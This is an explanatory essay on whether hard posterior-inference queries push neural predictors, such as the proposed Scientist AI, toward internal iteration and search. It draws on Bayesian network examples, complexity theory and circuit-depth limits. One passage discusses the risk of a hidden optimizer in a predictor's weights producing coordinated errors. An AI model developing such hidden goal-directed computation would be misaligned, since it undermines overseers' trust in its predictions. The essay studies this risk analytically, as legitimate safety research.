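# Hard Posterior Queries and Whether They Push Neural Networks Toward Internal Iteration

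## Posterior queries, trained predictors and the question of depth

Probabilistic inference means working out how likely a statement is, given some evidence and a model of how such evidence comes about. A doctor who reasons from symptoms back to diseases does it informally. On large models, exact methods can need more steps than any computer could carry out. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to produce the answers directly, so that most of the computation happens during training instead of when a question is asked.

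The subject matters for AI safety because some researchers want to build very capable systems that estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Such a system would face many queries that a neural network cannot answer exactly in one quick evaluation. Training might then favor networks that work through a problem in repeated internal steps. If those steps generate candidate answers and keep the better ones, the network is running a search, and researchers would need to explain why a supposedly goal-free predictor does that.

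### One posterior by hand

A posterior query asks for the probability of a statement given evidence, under a fixed probabilistic model. The tutorial *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* uses a standard teaching example with four yes/no variables: whether the sky is cloudy, whether the sprinkler ran, whether it rained, and whether the grass is wet. Clouds influence the sprinkler and the rain, and both of those influence the grass. A graph of such influences, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable, is a Bayesian network. (It has nothing to do with neural networks beyond the word.)

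The tables for the lawn hold nine numbers. The sky is cloudy with probability 0.5. The sprinkler runs with probability 0.1 if the sky is cloudy and 0.5 if it is clear. Rain falls with probability 0.8 if the sky is cloudy and 0.2 if it is clear. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if the sprinkler ran and it rained, 0.9 if only one of these happened, and 0 if neither did.

Someone sees wet grass and asks whether it rained. Enumeration finds the answer by listing every combination of the three unobserved variables and multiplying the relevant table entries for each.

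| Cloudy | Sprinkler | Rain | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.99 | 0.0396 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.0090 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.3240 |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| no | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.1800 |
| no | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.0450 |
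| no | no | no | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 | 0 |

The values add up to 0.6471, the probability of wet grass. The four rows with rain add up to 0.4581. Dividing the second sum by the first shows that wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.708. If the observer then learns that the sprinkler ran, the probability drops to 0.32, because a running sprinkler accounts for the wet grass and also suggests a clear sky. If the observer instead learns that the sprinkler did not run, rain is certain. The effect of one observation also depends on the others. Learning that the sprinkler ran lowers the probability of rain by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3, when nothing is known about the grass, but by 0.39 when the grass is known to be wet. A method that adds up a fixed weight for each observation therefore cannot answer every query about this lawn correctly.

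Enumeration is slow because it has to add so many terms. A model with n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ complete assignments, and observing k of the variables leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ terms to add. The medical model in *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (Walecki, Buchard and colleagues, 2018) has more than 1,000 variables, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. Cleverer methods rearrange the sum and are much faster on many graphs, but no known method is fast on every graph.

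The model itself stays small. If no variable has more than three direct influences, 8,000 numbers fully describe a model of 1,000 variables. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point to the same contrast in Go, where the rules fit in a page of code but optimal play is infeasible to compute.

### Training a network to give the answer

Amortized inference moves computation into training, so that each later query needs little. Walecki and colleagues trained a single neural network that takes any set of evidence and returns a posterior probability for every variable in the model. They drew complete assignments from the Bayesian network by sampling causes before effects, which is easy even when inference is hard. They then hid some of the values, gave the neural network the rest, and scored its probabilities against the complete assignment.

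The scoring rule was the log score, also known as cross-entropy. If the network gives probability q to a statement, its loss is −log q when the statement is true and −log(1 − q) when it is false. For evidence under which the true posterior is p, the average loss is therefore

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = p as the only minimum. On the lawn, with wet grass as the only evidence, an answer of 0.708 has an average loss of 0.604 in natural logarithms. An answer of 0.5 comes to 0.693 and an overconfident 0.95 to 0.911. Nobody has to show the network the number 0.708 for this to work. It sees many wet lawns, and on about 71 percent of them it rained.

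The loss above the attainable minimum has a standard form, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Over a whole training run, the excess loss is the sum of w(e) × D(pₑ, qₑ) over all patterns of evidence e, where w(e) is the share of training queries with that pattern. A wrong answer therefore adds to the excess loss in proportion to how wrong it is and how often the query comes up. Much of the dispute about internal iteration is about how large that product is for hard queries.

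The ideal minimizer is the posterior only if the rule for hiding values does not depend on those values. Walecki and colleagues drew separate random numbers for hiding true nodes and hiding false ones, so that the network would train on many mixtures of evidence. Under a rule like that, which nodes are hidden can give information about their values, so the minimizer can differ from the posterior.

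A network that fits the posterior exists in principle. *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models* (2017), an earlier paper on the method, derives this from the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. For yes/no variables the result is close to trivial, because each variable is true, false or unobserved. That gives 3ⁿ patterns of evidence, or 81 for the four variables in the lawn example, and a big enough network could store an answer for each. The theorem does not establish whether a network of practical size can fit the posterior, and with 1,000 variables there are far too many patterns to store.

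Walecki and colleagues trained their network on 3 × 10¹¹ samples, which took about six days on one graphics processor. Computing reference answers for their test sets by ordinary sampling took eight processors five days, and those answers were also estimates. The network's probabilities are not guaranteed to be unbiased, so the researchers used them to guide importance sampling rather than relying on them alone. This procedure, which runs outside the network, draws many candidates and weights each one by its probability under the true model divided by the probability with which the network proposed it.

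### One forward pass

A forward pass is one evaluation of a neural network. The first layer multiplies the input, here the encoded evidence, by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives the probabilities. The designer chooses the number of layers and their width before any query arrives, so a question with an obvious answer takes the same amount of arithmetic as one that requires combining forty symptoms.

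Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In a network of this kind, it grows with the number of layers and is the same for every query. Width also limits the network. With enough parallel hardware, a machine could compute all eight products in the lawn table at once and add them in three rounds, but the number of products doubles with each unobserved variable. A fixed network has too little width to compute exponentially many products at once and too few layers to compute them in turn. It can be accurate on large models only where some regularity allows a much smaller calculation to replace the full sum.

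An ordinary program has no such ceiling, because a loop can run ten times on an easy case and ten million times on a hard one. Instance-specific iteration is computation whose length can grow in this way with the difficulty of the query. A network can reproduce a few rounds of a loop by giving some of its layers to each round, but its depth limits the number of rounds. Language models that write out their reasoning get past the ceiling by running a new forward pass for every word or word fragment, with the earlier text as input, so their loop runs through the text and outside any single pass.

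### The Scientist AI proposal

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. They argue that systems trained to imitate people or maximize rewards can acquire goals that nobody chose, and that a system built only to explain and predict can avoid this. The design has a world model, which generates causal theories and weights them by simplicity and fit to the data, and an inference machine, a neural network that answers questions under those theories. Their example of why inference is hard is again wet grass. Predicting wet grass from rain is easy, but inferring rain from wet grass requires summing over every other cause, including causes not mentioned in the question. They chose amortized inference so that most of this computation would happen during training.

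*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. Its variables are statements in natural language, mathematics or code, so there is no short list of nodes. A Predictor Q takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), which approximates Pₙ(y | x), the posterior from conditioning a broad prior on a fixed dataset of n observations. The training objective must have that posterior as its unique minimizer, as the log score does in the lawn example. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and training must not select it for the effects its answers have once people use them. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK is the problem of eliciting what a model knows but does not report), Bengio (2025) compared the target to the laws of physics, which have no preference among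 states of the world. LawZero (2026), the research nonprofit behind the work, described the safety case in its announcement as a formal argument that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

The Predictor can answer a query by returning the neural network's output directly or by averaging over explanations proposed by another trained model, the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues write Q for both, so a claim about "the Predictor" may refer to a single forward pass or to a procedure made of many. They call the posterior intractable in general and state their accuracy results for the limit of ample data and computation, which every real Predictor will fall well short of. They leave measuring the uncertainty that comes from limited computation to future work.

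### From hard queries to search

The worry about internal iteration is a chain of four claims.

1. Exact inference is hard, so some posterior queries need more computation than one forward pass contains.
2. A predictor that answers in one pass will be wrong or vague on those queries.
3. Wrong and vague answers raise the loss, so training favors networks that carry out more instance-specific iteration internally.
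4. Iteration that copes with hard inference generates candidate explanations and keeps the better ones, so something like search appears inside the network.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues find the shortage of computation reassuring. They argue that an inference network never has spare capacity, so a complex hidden plan would use computation needed for prediction and make the network less accurate somewhere. That seems right for computation that does nothing for the predictions. But iteration that improves the predictions is a good use of computation, and the argument gives no reason to expect that networks won't do it.

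A more likely weak point in the argument is the difference between worst-case hardness and the hardness of the queries in training. A query favors iteration only if one pass gets it wrong and a feasible number of further steps would get it right. Many queries are easy enough for one pass, and others are so hard that no amount of iteration a network could fit would help. The remaining queries may be rare, and the rarer they are, the less they contribute to the excess loss.

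The network can also hedge. Suppose it cannot tell apart two equally common groups of queries, one with a true posterior of 0.99 and the other with 0.01. Its best answer to all of them is 0.5, which is calibrated because half of the statements are true across the two groups. Answering 0.5 adds about 0.64 to the loss per query compared with exact answers, whereas always answering 0.99 would add about 2.25 on average. Hedging therefore removes most of the penalty but leaves some incentive to compute further. If such queries make up one in 10,000, solving them all would lower the average loss by about 0.00006, and using the same layers for something else may lower it more. For some uses, a hedged answer is good enough. In his talk, Bengio treats the Predictor as a classifier with the answers true, false and unknown, and recommends caution whenever the answer is unknown.

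Iteration may happen outside the network. Walecki and colleagues did this with importance sampling, and the Scientist AI would do it by averaging over the Explainer's proposals. When ordinary code runs the loop, engineers can read and log it, and the network only has to do each step well. But the Explainer is itself a trained network, so some of the pressure toward internal iteration may move there.

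Whether iteration amounts to search depends on the procedure. Enumeration is iterative, but it keeps every row of the table, however improbable, and weights each by its probability. A method that looks through a huge space for the few explanations that carry most of the probability generates candidates and selects among them, so "search" describes it better. It still judges explanations by how well they account for the evidence, whereas an agent's criterion concerns what happens in the world afterwards. The formal version discusses whether a trained network might shift from the first criterion to the second. Bengio and colleagues list an optimizer hidden in the Predictor's weights as a remaining concern, but reply that to do harm it would have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they argue training is very unlikely to produce.

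## Why exact and approximate inference are hard in the worst case

The claim that some posterior queries need enormous amounts of computation rests on a few theorems from the 1990s, chiefly by Gregory Cooper, Dan Roth, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby. Their proofs all encode a logic problem as a query about a Bayesian network, so a fast program for posterior queries would also solve the logic problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast program for the logic problem exists.

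### Satisfiability, NP, #P and PP

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to yes/no variables makes a formula true, where the formula joins the variables with "and", "or" and "not". In the standard form, 3SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅" is false only when x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₅ is false.

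A program counts as fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes/no problems that such programs can solve. NP contains the yes/no problems for which a fast program can check a proposed solution. 3SAT is in NP because checking an assignment only takes a pass through the clauses. A problem is NP-hard if every NP problem translates into it. 3SAT is NP-hard, so a fast program for 3SAT would solve every NP problem. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything outside P, but Chavez and Cooper wrote in *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) that the vast majority of theorists believe it does.

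#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the counting version, which asks how many solutions there are. PP asks whether more than half of all assignments are solutions. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. If a formula contains no "not", setting every variable to true satisfies it, yet counting all of its solutions is still as hard as any problem in #P.

Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode a Boolean formula. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin flip, further nodes compute "and", "or" and "not" from their parents, and the last node holds the truth value of the whole formula. With n variables and s satisfying assignments, the last node is true with probability s/2ⁿ. Deciding whether this probability is above zero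 therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem.

Multiplying the exact value by 2ⁿ gives s, so exact inference is #P-hard. Researchers usually credit this result to Roth's 1996 journal article, though Chavez and Cooper stated it in 1990. The PP question is whether the last node is true with probability above one half. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) credit Littman, Majercik and Pitassi with proving that a variant of inference is PP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in PP.

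Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate every conditional probability to within a fixed absolute error below 1/2, where absolute error is the distance from the true probability. The result cannot extend to an error of 1/2, because always answering 0.5 is never off by more than that. According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016), the proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per node. Huggins notes that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot meet the bound either, unless such algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

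### One network for every formula

A variant of these constructions keeps the network fixed and puts the formula into the evidence. A trained predictor is in the same position, with one model and many queries. For n variables, the network contains:

- n fair coins;
- a switch Z, with P(Z = 1) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ);
- one clause node for every possible clause on three different coins, which is true if the coins satisfy the clause or if Z = 1, and false otherwise.

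With 40 coins, the network has 79,040 clause nodes. Each has four parents and a 16-row table, so the network is easy to write down.

To pose a formula as a query, observe that all of its clause nodes are true and leave the other clause nodes unobserved. Call this evidence e. If Z = 1, every clause node is true however the coins land, so e is certain. If Z = 0, e occurs only when the coins land on one of the s satisfying assignments, which has probability s/2ⁿ. Therefore

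P(Z = 0, e) = 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ) × s/2ⁿ = s/(1 + 2ⁿ)

P(Z = 1, e) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

and dividing P(Z = 0, e) by the sum of the two gives

P(Z = 0 | e) = s/(s + 1).

The posterior is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2 if it is satisfiable. An estimate with absolute error below 1/4 is therefore less than 1/4 in the first case and greater than 1/4 in the second, so an algorithm that produces even such rough estimates can decide 3SAT.

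With three coins, for example, there are eight possible clauses, and each rules out a different one of the eight assignments. Observing that one clause is true leaves s = 7 and a posterior of 7/8. After seven clauses, s = 1 and the posterior is 1/2. The eighth clause rules out the last assignment, and the posterior drops to 0.

Making Z = 1 rarer widens the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. If the odds of Z = 1 are 1 to K × 2ⁿ, the same calculation gives a posterior of Ks/(Ks + 1). With K = 99, the posterior is at least 0.99 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for an unsatisfiable one, so any approximation with error below 0.495 still distinguishes them. Increasing K extends the hardness to every fixed error below 1/2.

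Recovering the exact count takes much more precision. With 40 coins and s near 2³⁹, the posteriors for s and s + 1 solutions differ by about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. According to Huggins, Roth showed that relative approximation is itself #P-complete. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) argues that approximate counting with a multiplicative tolerance and probabilistic guarantees is provably easier than exact counting, given a device that solves NP problems. These claims appear to conflict, but both can hold if the permitted error in Roth's case may shrink as the problem grows, because a precise enough approximation can be rounded to the exact count.

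The variant uses more evidence than Dagum and Luby's proof, which observes one variable. The fixed network for 40 coins allows only about 158,000 different single observations, so a query with one observed variable cannot encode an arbitrary formula. Their proof therefore has to build the formula into the network. This argument does not address what long precomputation on one fixed network could achieve.

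### Evidence makes rough answers hard

Without evidence, the clause network is easy to query. Each run of forward sampling tosses the coins and the switch, then computes the clause nodes. The estimate is the fraction of runs in which the statement is true. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance that N runs give an error of t or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nt²). For an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, N is ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,445 runs. A larger network makes each run longer but does not increase the number of runs. Only extreme precision is hard. Kwisthout points out that an absolute error below 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ is enough to solve PP-hard problems even with no evidence.

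A conditional probability is a ratio, P(h, e)/P(e), and estimates accurate to within 0.01 are useless when both numbers are around 10⁻¹². Rejection sampling runs the model forward and keeps only the runs that match the evidence. If the evidence has probability 2⁻⁴⁰, it keeps about one run in 1.1 × 10¹². Collecting 18,445 matching runs takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs in total, or 235 days at a billion runs per second. In the network with 40 coins, the evidence for an unsatisfiable formula has almost exactly this probability, and so does the combination of forty independent findings, each with probability 1/2.

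Likelihood weighting wastes fewer runs than rejection sampling. It fixes the observed variables at their observed values, samples the rest, and weights each run by the probability of the observations given the sampled parents. *8.6 Stochastic Simulation*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, gives an example in which fire has probability 0.01, and smoke appears with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.01 otherwise. When smoke is observed, rejection sampling discards about 98 percent of 1,000 runs. Likelihood weighting keeps all of them, with weight 0.9 for runs with fire and 0.01 for the others. But it gains nothing on the clause network, because every clause table contains only zeros and ones. A run that violates an observed clause gets weight 0, which has the same effect as discarding it.

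Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that the number of runs needed for a given relative error is proportional to one over the probability being estimated, which nobody knows in advance. Even determining whether that number is finite is NP-hard, because it requires determining whether the probability is above zero.

Markov chain methods start from a state that agrees with the evidence and resample one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. Chavez and Cooper reported that the number of trials one such method needs grows without limit as the network's probabilities approach 0 and 1. The clause network shows why. While Z = 1, the clauses don't affect how the chain resamples the coins, and Z can switch to 0 only when the coins happen to satisfy every observed clause. If only one of 2⁴⁰ assignments satisfies them,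 nothing guides the chain toward it, so although each step takes little computation, the chain may need around a trillion steps.

### Trees and treewidth

One way to rearrange the sum over assignments is variable elimination, and the lawn example shows how it works. The only tables that mention clouds are those for clouds, sprinkler and rain, so clouds can be summed out first. That leaves one table over the sprinkler and the rain:

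| Sprinkler | Rain | Probability | Times P(wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.09 | 0.0891 |
| yes | no | 0.21 | 0.1890 |
| no | yes | 0.41 | 0.3690 |
| no | no | 0.29 | 0 |

The rows with rain add up to 0.4581 and all rows to 0.6471, the same totals enumeration gave. The saving is small with four variables, but on a chain of 1,000 yes/no variables, where each depends only on the one before, elimination needs about 4,000 multiplications instead of a sum of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms.

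Eliminating a variable produces a new table over all the variables that shared a table with it, so the cost depends on how large these tables become. Treewidth measures this size. It is defined on the network's graph after connecting any two parents of the same node and dropping the arrow directions. Eliminating a variable from this graph connects its remaining neighbors to each other. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbors that any variable has when it is eliminated, under the order that makes this number smallest. A chain or a tree has treewidth 1, and the lawn has treewidth 2.

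With n yes/no variables and treewidth w, elimination takes roughly n × 2ʷ⁺¹ steps once someone has found a good elimination order. For 1,000 variables, that is about two million steps at treewidth 10 and 2 × 10¹⁸ at treewidth 50. Kwisthout and colleagues mention a guideline among network builders to give each variable few parents. This helps but does not guarantee a small treewidth. In a 32 × 32 grid where each variable depends on its neighbors above and to the left, no variable has more than two parents, yet the treewidth is 32 and elimination takes about nine trillion steps.

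The treewidth that matters also depends on the query. The full clause network has treewidth n because every pair of coins shares a clause node, but unobserved clause nodes drop out of the sum because their probabilities add up to one. If a formula's clauses form a chain, with each clause sharing two coins with the next, elimination answers the query quickly even with thousands of coins. The same model can therefore have both very easy and very hard queries.

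Kwisthout and colleagues proved that small treewidth is also necessary, in a limited sense. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some c above 1. Under that assumption, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks runs in polynomial time when treewidth is large. They left open whether some other special structure could make particular networks easy. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, reached a broader result for yes/no variables. Under hypotheses from complexity theory and graph theory, they found that no class of models with unbounded treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth.

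### Probabilities away from 0 and 1

The clause network relies on extreme probabilities. Its clause tables contain only zeros and ones, and its switch is almost never on. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, showed that ruling out such probabilities can make approximation tractable. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest conditional probability over all settings of the variable's parents, and the local variance bound B is the largest ratio of highest to lowest across all values of all variables. In the lawn example, the ratio is 4 for rain and 5 for the sprinkler. Wet grass has no finite ratio, because its probability is 0 when it didn't rain and the sprinkler was off.

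The 1997 algorithm, a variant of likelihood weighting, reaches a fixed relative error in polynomial time with high probability. In the abstract, this result covers all networks without extreme conditional probabilities, and Huggins repeats it in that form. Kwisthout gives the full conditions, which include a bound on the number of evidence variables and require B to be bounded only for the query and evidence variables. He reports that, without the bound on the number of evidence variables, Dagum and Luby showed that approximation is NP-hard for any absolute error below 1/2 and any B above 1.

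The limit is needed because each observation can change the ratio between two runs' weights by a factor of up to B. After k observations the weights can differ by a factor of up to Bᵏ, so a few lucky runs may dominate the estimate. With B = 2 and k = 40, that factor is 2⁴⁰.

Many weak observations can also have the effect of a strong one. Suppose each clause node is replaced by 2n noisy copies, each true with probability 2/3 if the clause is satisfied or Z = 1, and 1/3 otherwise. Observing that all the copies are true halves the weight of a violating assignment 2n times, so all 2ⁿ assignments together contribute at most 2⁻ⁿ through violations. A fair coin with n observed copies that each favor Z = 0 by two to one can likewise replace the rare switch. The posterior of Z = 0 is again almost exactly s/(s + 1), although every probability in the network is 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Inference can therefore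 remain hard even when every table is noisy, provided there is enough evidence.

More evidence can also make a query easier. Dagum and Chavez analyzed a Markov chain algorithm whose running time depends on the dependence value, a product over all unobserved variables of how strongly each depends on its unobserved parents. A variable whose parents are all observed contributes a factor of 1, so observing more variables tends to shrink the product. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the dependence value grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This condition is demanding, because 1,000 variables that each contribute a factor of 1.1 give a product of about 2 × 10⁴¹.

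### Worst cases and typical queries

Assuming P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness theorem rules out a program that is fast and accurate on every input, but it doesn't show how common the hard inputs are. *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) recommends estimating a model's treewidth before turning to approximation, and reports numerous cases where low treewidth made exact inference possible on problems that had looked too complex. Random graphs often lack this structure. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* includes the result that a random graph with enough edges relative to its number of nodes almost surely has a treewidth proportional to its size.

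For a trained predictor, the source of the queries matters as much as the model. Walecki and colleagues generated training queries by running their medical model forward. Suppose we do the same with the clause network, using 40 coins. All clauses of an unsatisfiable formula can be true only when Z = 1, and Z = 1 occurs about once in 10¹² runs. A predictor that ignored the evidence and always gave Z = 1 its prior probability would have an average excess loss of at most 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Training would therefore barely favor a network that solves formulas, even though the query is NP-hard.

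A user can still type in a particular formula to find out whether it has a solution, and the predictor would then face a query that almost never appeared in its training data. Forward sampling also does not make every question about the clause network easy. Inferring how the coins landed from clauses that a real run made true might be hard even on typical samples. NP-hardness does not settle this, because it is about worst-case hardness and the question is about average-case hardness.

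## What a fixed network can compute in one forward pass

Training is a very long computation on one fixed model, and in principle it might prepare fast answers to every later query. The trained network's serial depth and its size (the total number of weights and arithmetic steps) limit what training can prepare. Discussions of intractability often conflate these two limits. A loop inside the network gets around a limit on serial depth, but a limit on size applies with or without loops.

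### Weights as precomputed advice

Complexity theorists model precomputation as "advice". *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2011) defines advice as a string that depends only on the length of the input and that a program can read without having to compute it. The advice may hold the result of an arbitrarily long calculation, or even information that no program could compute, but its length must grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with such advice.

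The weights of a trained predictor fit this definition because training fixes them before any query arrives and every query of a given format uses the same weights.

The clause network, which depends only on the number of coins n, turns this into a limit. With 50 coins there are 19,600 triples and eight clauses for each, which makes 156,800 clause nodes. A formula is a choice of which clause nodes to observe as true, so queries on this one network can encode 2¹⁵⁶⁸⁰⁰ different formulas. Suppose that for every n someone could train a predictor of polynomial size that estimates the posterior with error below 1/4 on every pattern of evidence. Comparing its estimate with 1/4 would then decide any formula, as in the earlier reduction. One run of the predictor takes polynomial time, and its weights serve as polynomial advice, so 3SAT would be in P/poly, along with every other problem in NP.

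Cadoli and colleagues cite Karp and Lipton's 1980 proof that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level in this situation. The hierarchy extends NP. An NP problem asks whether some x passes an easy check. A problem at the second level can ask whether some x passes the check for every y, like asking whether a player has an opening move that beats every reply. Higher levels add further alternations, and this collapse would mean that these add no power. Most researchers in structural complexity consider this very unlikely. Assuming that the hierarchy doesn't collapse is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, since P = NP would also collapse it.

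The argument covers every predictor whose total computation is polynomial, including a recurrent network that loops a polynomial number of times. It applies only if the predictor must be accurate on every pattern of evidence, so it does not rule out a predictor that fails on some patterns.

### Preparing one model for many questions

Cadoli and colleagues also describe a theory of preprocessing that closely matches amortized inference. It splits a reasoning problem into a fixed part, available long in advance, and a varying part that arrives later. A problem is "compilable to P" if the fixed part has a polynomial-size digest that lets a program answer each later question in polynomial time, however long the digest takes to prepare. In amortized inference, the Bayesian network is the fixed part, the evidence is the varying part, and the trained weights are the digest.

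Preprocessing does help with some hard problems. Cadoli and colleagues point to NP problems in belief revision that preprocessing makes solvable in polynomial time. Belief revision is the study of how to update a set of statements when new information contradicts it. Ordinary propositional inference, which asks whether a formula follows from a knowledge base, stays hard even after preprocessing unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

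Abduction, which is closer to diagnosis, looks for causes that would explain an observation, as when a driver infers a dead battery from a car that won't start. In *Compilability of Abduction*, Liberatore and Schaerf fix the theory linking causes to effects and let the observations vary. They conclude that deciding whether an explanation exists is hard for the second level of the hierarchy even after arbitrary preprocessing. Their proof uses a theory that contains every possible three-literal clause, each with its own switch. The observations turn on the clauses that a particular problem needs and turn off the rest, and the clause network uses the same method.

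These results depend on the evidence being able to specify any problem instance. If each query could include only one observed variable, a table of polynomial size could store every answer.

### Fixed layers as shallow circuits

The limit on depth comes from another part of complexity theory, the study of circuits. A circuit is a diagram of simple gates wired together. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes the classes that matter here. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or" and "not" gates, where one gate may read any number of inputs. These circuits cannot compute whether the number of ones among n bits is odd. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half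 of their inputs are 1.

Majority gates make counting easy. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1. A circuit can compute parity by using one such gate for each k from 1 to n and adding their outputs with alternating signs. If three bits are 1, the first three gates output 1 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four bits are 1, the sum is 0. The circuit has the same depth for a thousand bits as for ten.

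Most language models are transformers. In each layer, attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions, and each position then processes its result separately. Averaging is much like counting, so a threshold circuit can reproduce one layer in constant depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers stay within AC⁰ if their numbers have constant precision and within TC⁰ if the precision grows with the input, even at polynomial width. For standard attention, *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses earlier work to show that a TC⁰ circuit can match such a transformer up to an exponentially small error, and takes this as evidence that one pass cannot determine whether two nodes of a given graph are connected.

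The evidence depends on unproved assumptions. According to *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), the strongest known lower bounds for TC⁰ only show that some problems need slightly more than n connections. These bounds are too weak to rule out any natural task for a constant-depth transformer, and the paper calls improving them a major open question.

The conjectured limits do not apply if the neural network can be exponentially wide. For the 50-coin clause network, it can have one hidden unit for each of the 2⁵⁰ assignments. An assignment violates exactly one of the eight clauses on each triple of coins, so its unit reads the 19,600 nodes for the clauses it violates. The unit outputs 1 if the evidence includes none of these clauses and 0 otherwise. The outputs add up to s, the number of satisfying assignments, and a final function converts s to the posterior s/(s +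 1). This network computes the exact posterior for every formula with a single hidden layer, but it needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ connections, and that number more than doubles with each additional coin.

### How many dependent steps fit into the layers

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the depth limit on a task that does require one step after another in *Ceiling of a Task*. The input is a list of n elements from A₅, the group of 60 rotations of an icosahedron, and the answer is the result of applying them in order. This task can be written as a posterior query in a Bayesian network where each hidden state is the previous state turned by an observed rotation. The posterior for the last state puts all its probability on one of the 60 orientations, and variable elimination finds it in n steps.

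He and colleagues put the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on long lists at chance, 1/60 or about 0.0167. This limit must rest on a conjecture. Combining neighboring rotations in pairs gives the answer in log₂ n rounds, so proving that constant depth is not enough would separate TC⁰ from circuits of logarithmic depth, which nobody has done.

Small transformers that learned to write down the running product after each element reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Other models had to answer without writing anything, although their training supplied the correct running product at every position. Of these, models with two layers could follow about 8 elements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about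 110. Depth therefore limits the length a real network can handle, and each doubling of the layers raised that limit almost fourfold.

A predictor can also fail on a query that its layers could handle, because training does not find the solution. For another group, A₄ × Z₅, a shallow circuit solves the task at any length, but training did not find it, so four-layer models without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128. Models that learned to write only every k-th product stayed at chance. For small k this looks like a training failure too, since four layers were enough for about 30 elements in one pass.

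Running a network a fixed number of times does not change its complexity class, because ten passes of constant depth still have constant depth. He and colleagues apply this to models that take a constant number of internal "latent" steps before answering. In theory, such a model can leave the class only if the number of steps grows with the input length. But ten passes still have ten times the depth of one, which may be enough for the input lengths that occur in practice.

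### Opaque serial depth

Circuit classes describe what happens as inputs grow, but they don't give a number for a particular network. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed one. They define the depth of a network as

Depth(f) = the smallest possible longest path, over all circuits that compute f and have a size polynomial in the number of weights.

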